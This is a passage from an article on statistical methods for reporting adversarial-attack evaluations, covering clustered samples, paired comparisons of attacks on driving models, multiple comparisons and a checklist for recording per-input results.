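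Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results on other inputs and widens the ordinary interval to match. This raised coverage to at least 93% for scores based on the average attempt. For scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, coverage was still only 76% to 85% on the more concentrated samples. Attack success rates over many attempts have the same form, so their intervals probably need similar caution.

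Repeated responses to one prompt also form a group, so 20 responses to each of 100 prompts are not 2,000 independent trials. Miller advises averaging the responses to each prompt before calculating the standard error across prompts. Extra responses per prompt reduce the variance of the score only up to a point, and reducing it further requires more prompts. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, four responses per question halve the variance compared with one response, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds.

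Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments five times and compared UniAda with UniEqual, its equal-weights version, using t-tests with the five runs as the sample. Every run used the same videos and driving models, so the runs differed only through randomness in the attack, such as the order in which it processed the frames. For the average steering error on MotionTransformer, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the two attacks were equal) was 0.00003. This is strong evidence that UniAda's lead on those seven videos is not due to that randomness, but it is little evidence of how the attacks would compare on other videos. Fifty runs would make the p-value smaller but would not help with this, because they would use the same scenes.

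### Comparing two attacks on the same inputs

When two attacks run on the same inputs, the evaluator should subtract one error from the other on each input and calculate the interval from the differences. Inputs that are easy for one attack are often easy for the other, and subtraction removes that shared variation.

On CILRS, UniAda's mean steering error was 7.0° higher than UniEqual's. Treating the two sets of seven video averages as unrelated gives a standard error of 6.2° for the difference and an interval from about −7° to 21°. Pairing them by video reduces the standard error to 2.6°. The table compares the published p-values with ones calculated from the paired video averages.

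| Driving model | UniAda's lead | p-value, five runs | p-value, seven videos | 95% interval, seven videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 7.0° | 0.000003 | 0.035 | 0.7° to 13.2° |
| CILR | 3.0° | 0.0009 | 0.13 | −1.3° to 7.3° |
| MotionTransformer | 0.5° | 0.00003 | 0.11 | −0.1° to 1.0° |

UniAda's lead on CILRS probably extends to similar videos. On the other two models, seven videos are too few to tell. The success-rate curves of DeepBillboard and Perturbation Attack cross on CILRS. The same calculation for these two attacks gives DeepBillboard a lead of 3.4°, with an interval from −4.6° to 11.4°, so even their order by mean error is uncertain.

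Pairing matters for success rates as well, because the same two rates can be strong or weak evidence of a difference, depending on which inputs each attack broke. Suppose one attack succeeds on 60 of 100 independent inputs and another on 50. If the attacks were equally strong, each input that only one of them broke would be equally likely to have been broken by either. The first attack may have broken everything the second did and ten more. The probability of all ten going the same way by chance is 0.2%. But the first attack may instead have broken 35 inputs that the second didn't, while the second broke 25 that the first didn't. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 25% of the time.

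With six attacks there are 15 pairs to compare, and some will probably look different by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses repeated-measures analysis of variance to extend the paired test to several models at once. An evaluator could use it to check whether the attacks differ at all before comparing individual pairs.

### A reporting procedure

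The first three items below belong in a dated note that the evaluator writes before running any attack.

| | What to report | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Error definition: signed, absolute or squared, and measured from the original prediction, the truth or a target | Taking a signed mean near zero as a weak attack when large errors in opposite directions cancelled |
| 2 | Budget ε, with its norm and pixel scale, and the number of attempts | Crediting the method for a larger budget or more tries |
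| 3 | Threshold δ and the reason for it | Taking a threshold that someone chose to favour one attack as a neutral one |
| 4 | The full success-rate curve | Assuming that the ranking at one threshold holds at all of them |
| 5 | Mean, median, and the share of total error from the top 1%, 5% and 10% of inputs | Taking a mean that a few outliers dominate as the typical effect |
| 6 | The number of failed searches and missing outputs, and how they enter each figure | Ranking an attack highly because its hardest inputs are missing from the average |
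| 7 | Results by class, video or type of request | Applying the overall rate to a group where the attack rarely or almost always works |
| 8 | Intervals, the number of independent groups, and paired differences between attacks | Taking a chance gap as a real lead, or 248 frames as 248 scenes |
| 9 | Per-input errors | Applying a published success rate to a system with a different tolerance |

For the eighth item, Miller suggests a compact format, with the standard error in brackets under each score and the number of groups beside the number of questions. An interval covers only sampling error, not a judge's mistakes.

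The file of per-input errors should have one row for each attempt, not each input. Each row should contain the input's identifier and group, the attack, the budget, the random seed, the outputs before and after the attack, the correct answer if there is one, and the size of the perturbation. Failed attempts should also have rows, with a code for the reason, because a blank or a zero could be mistaken for a measurement. For language models, the row should also include the full response so that someone else can grade it with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their study of attack success rates because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse.
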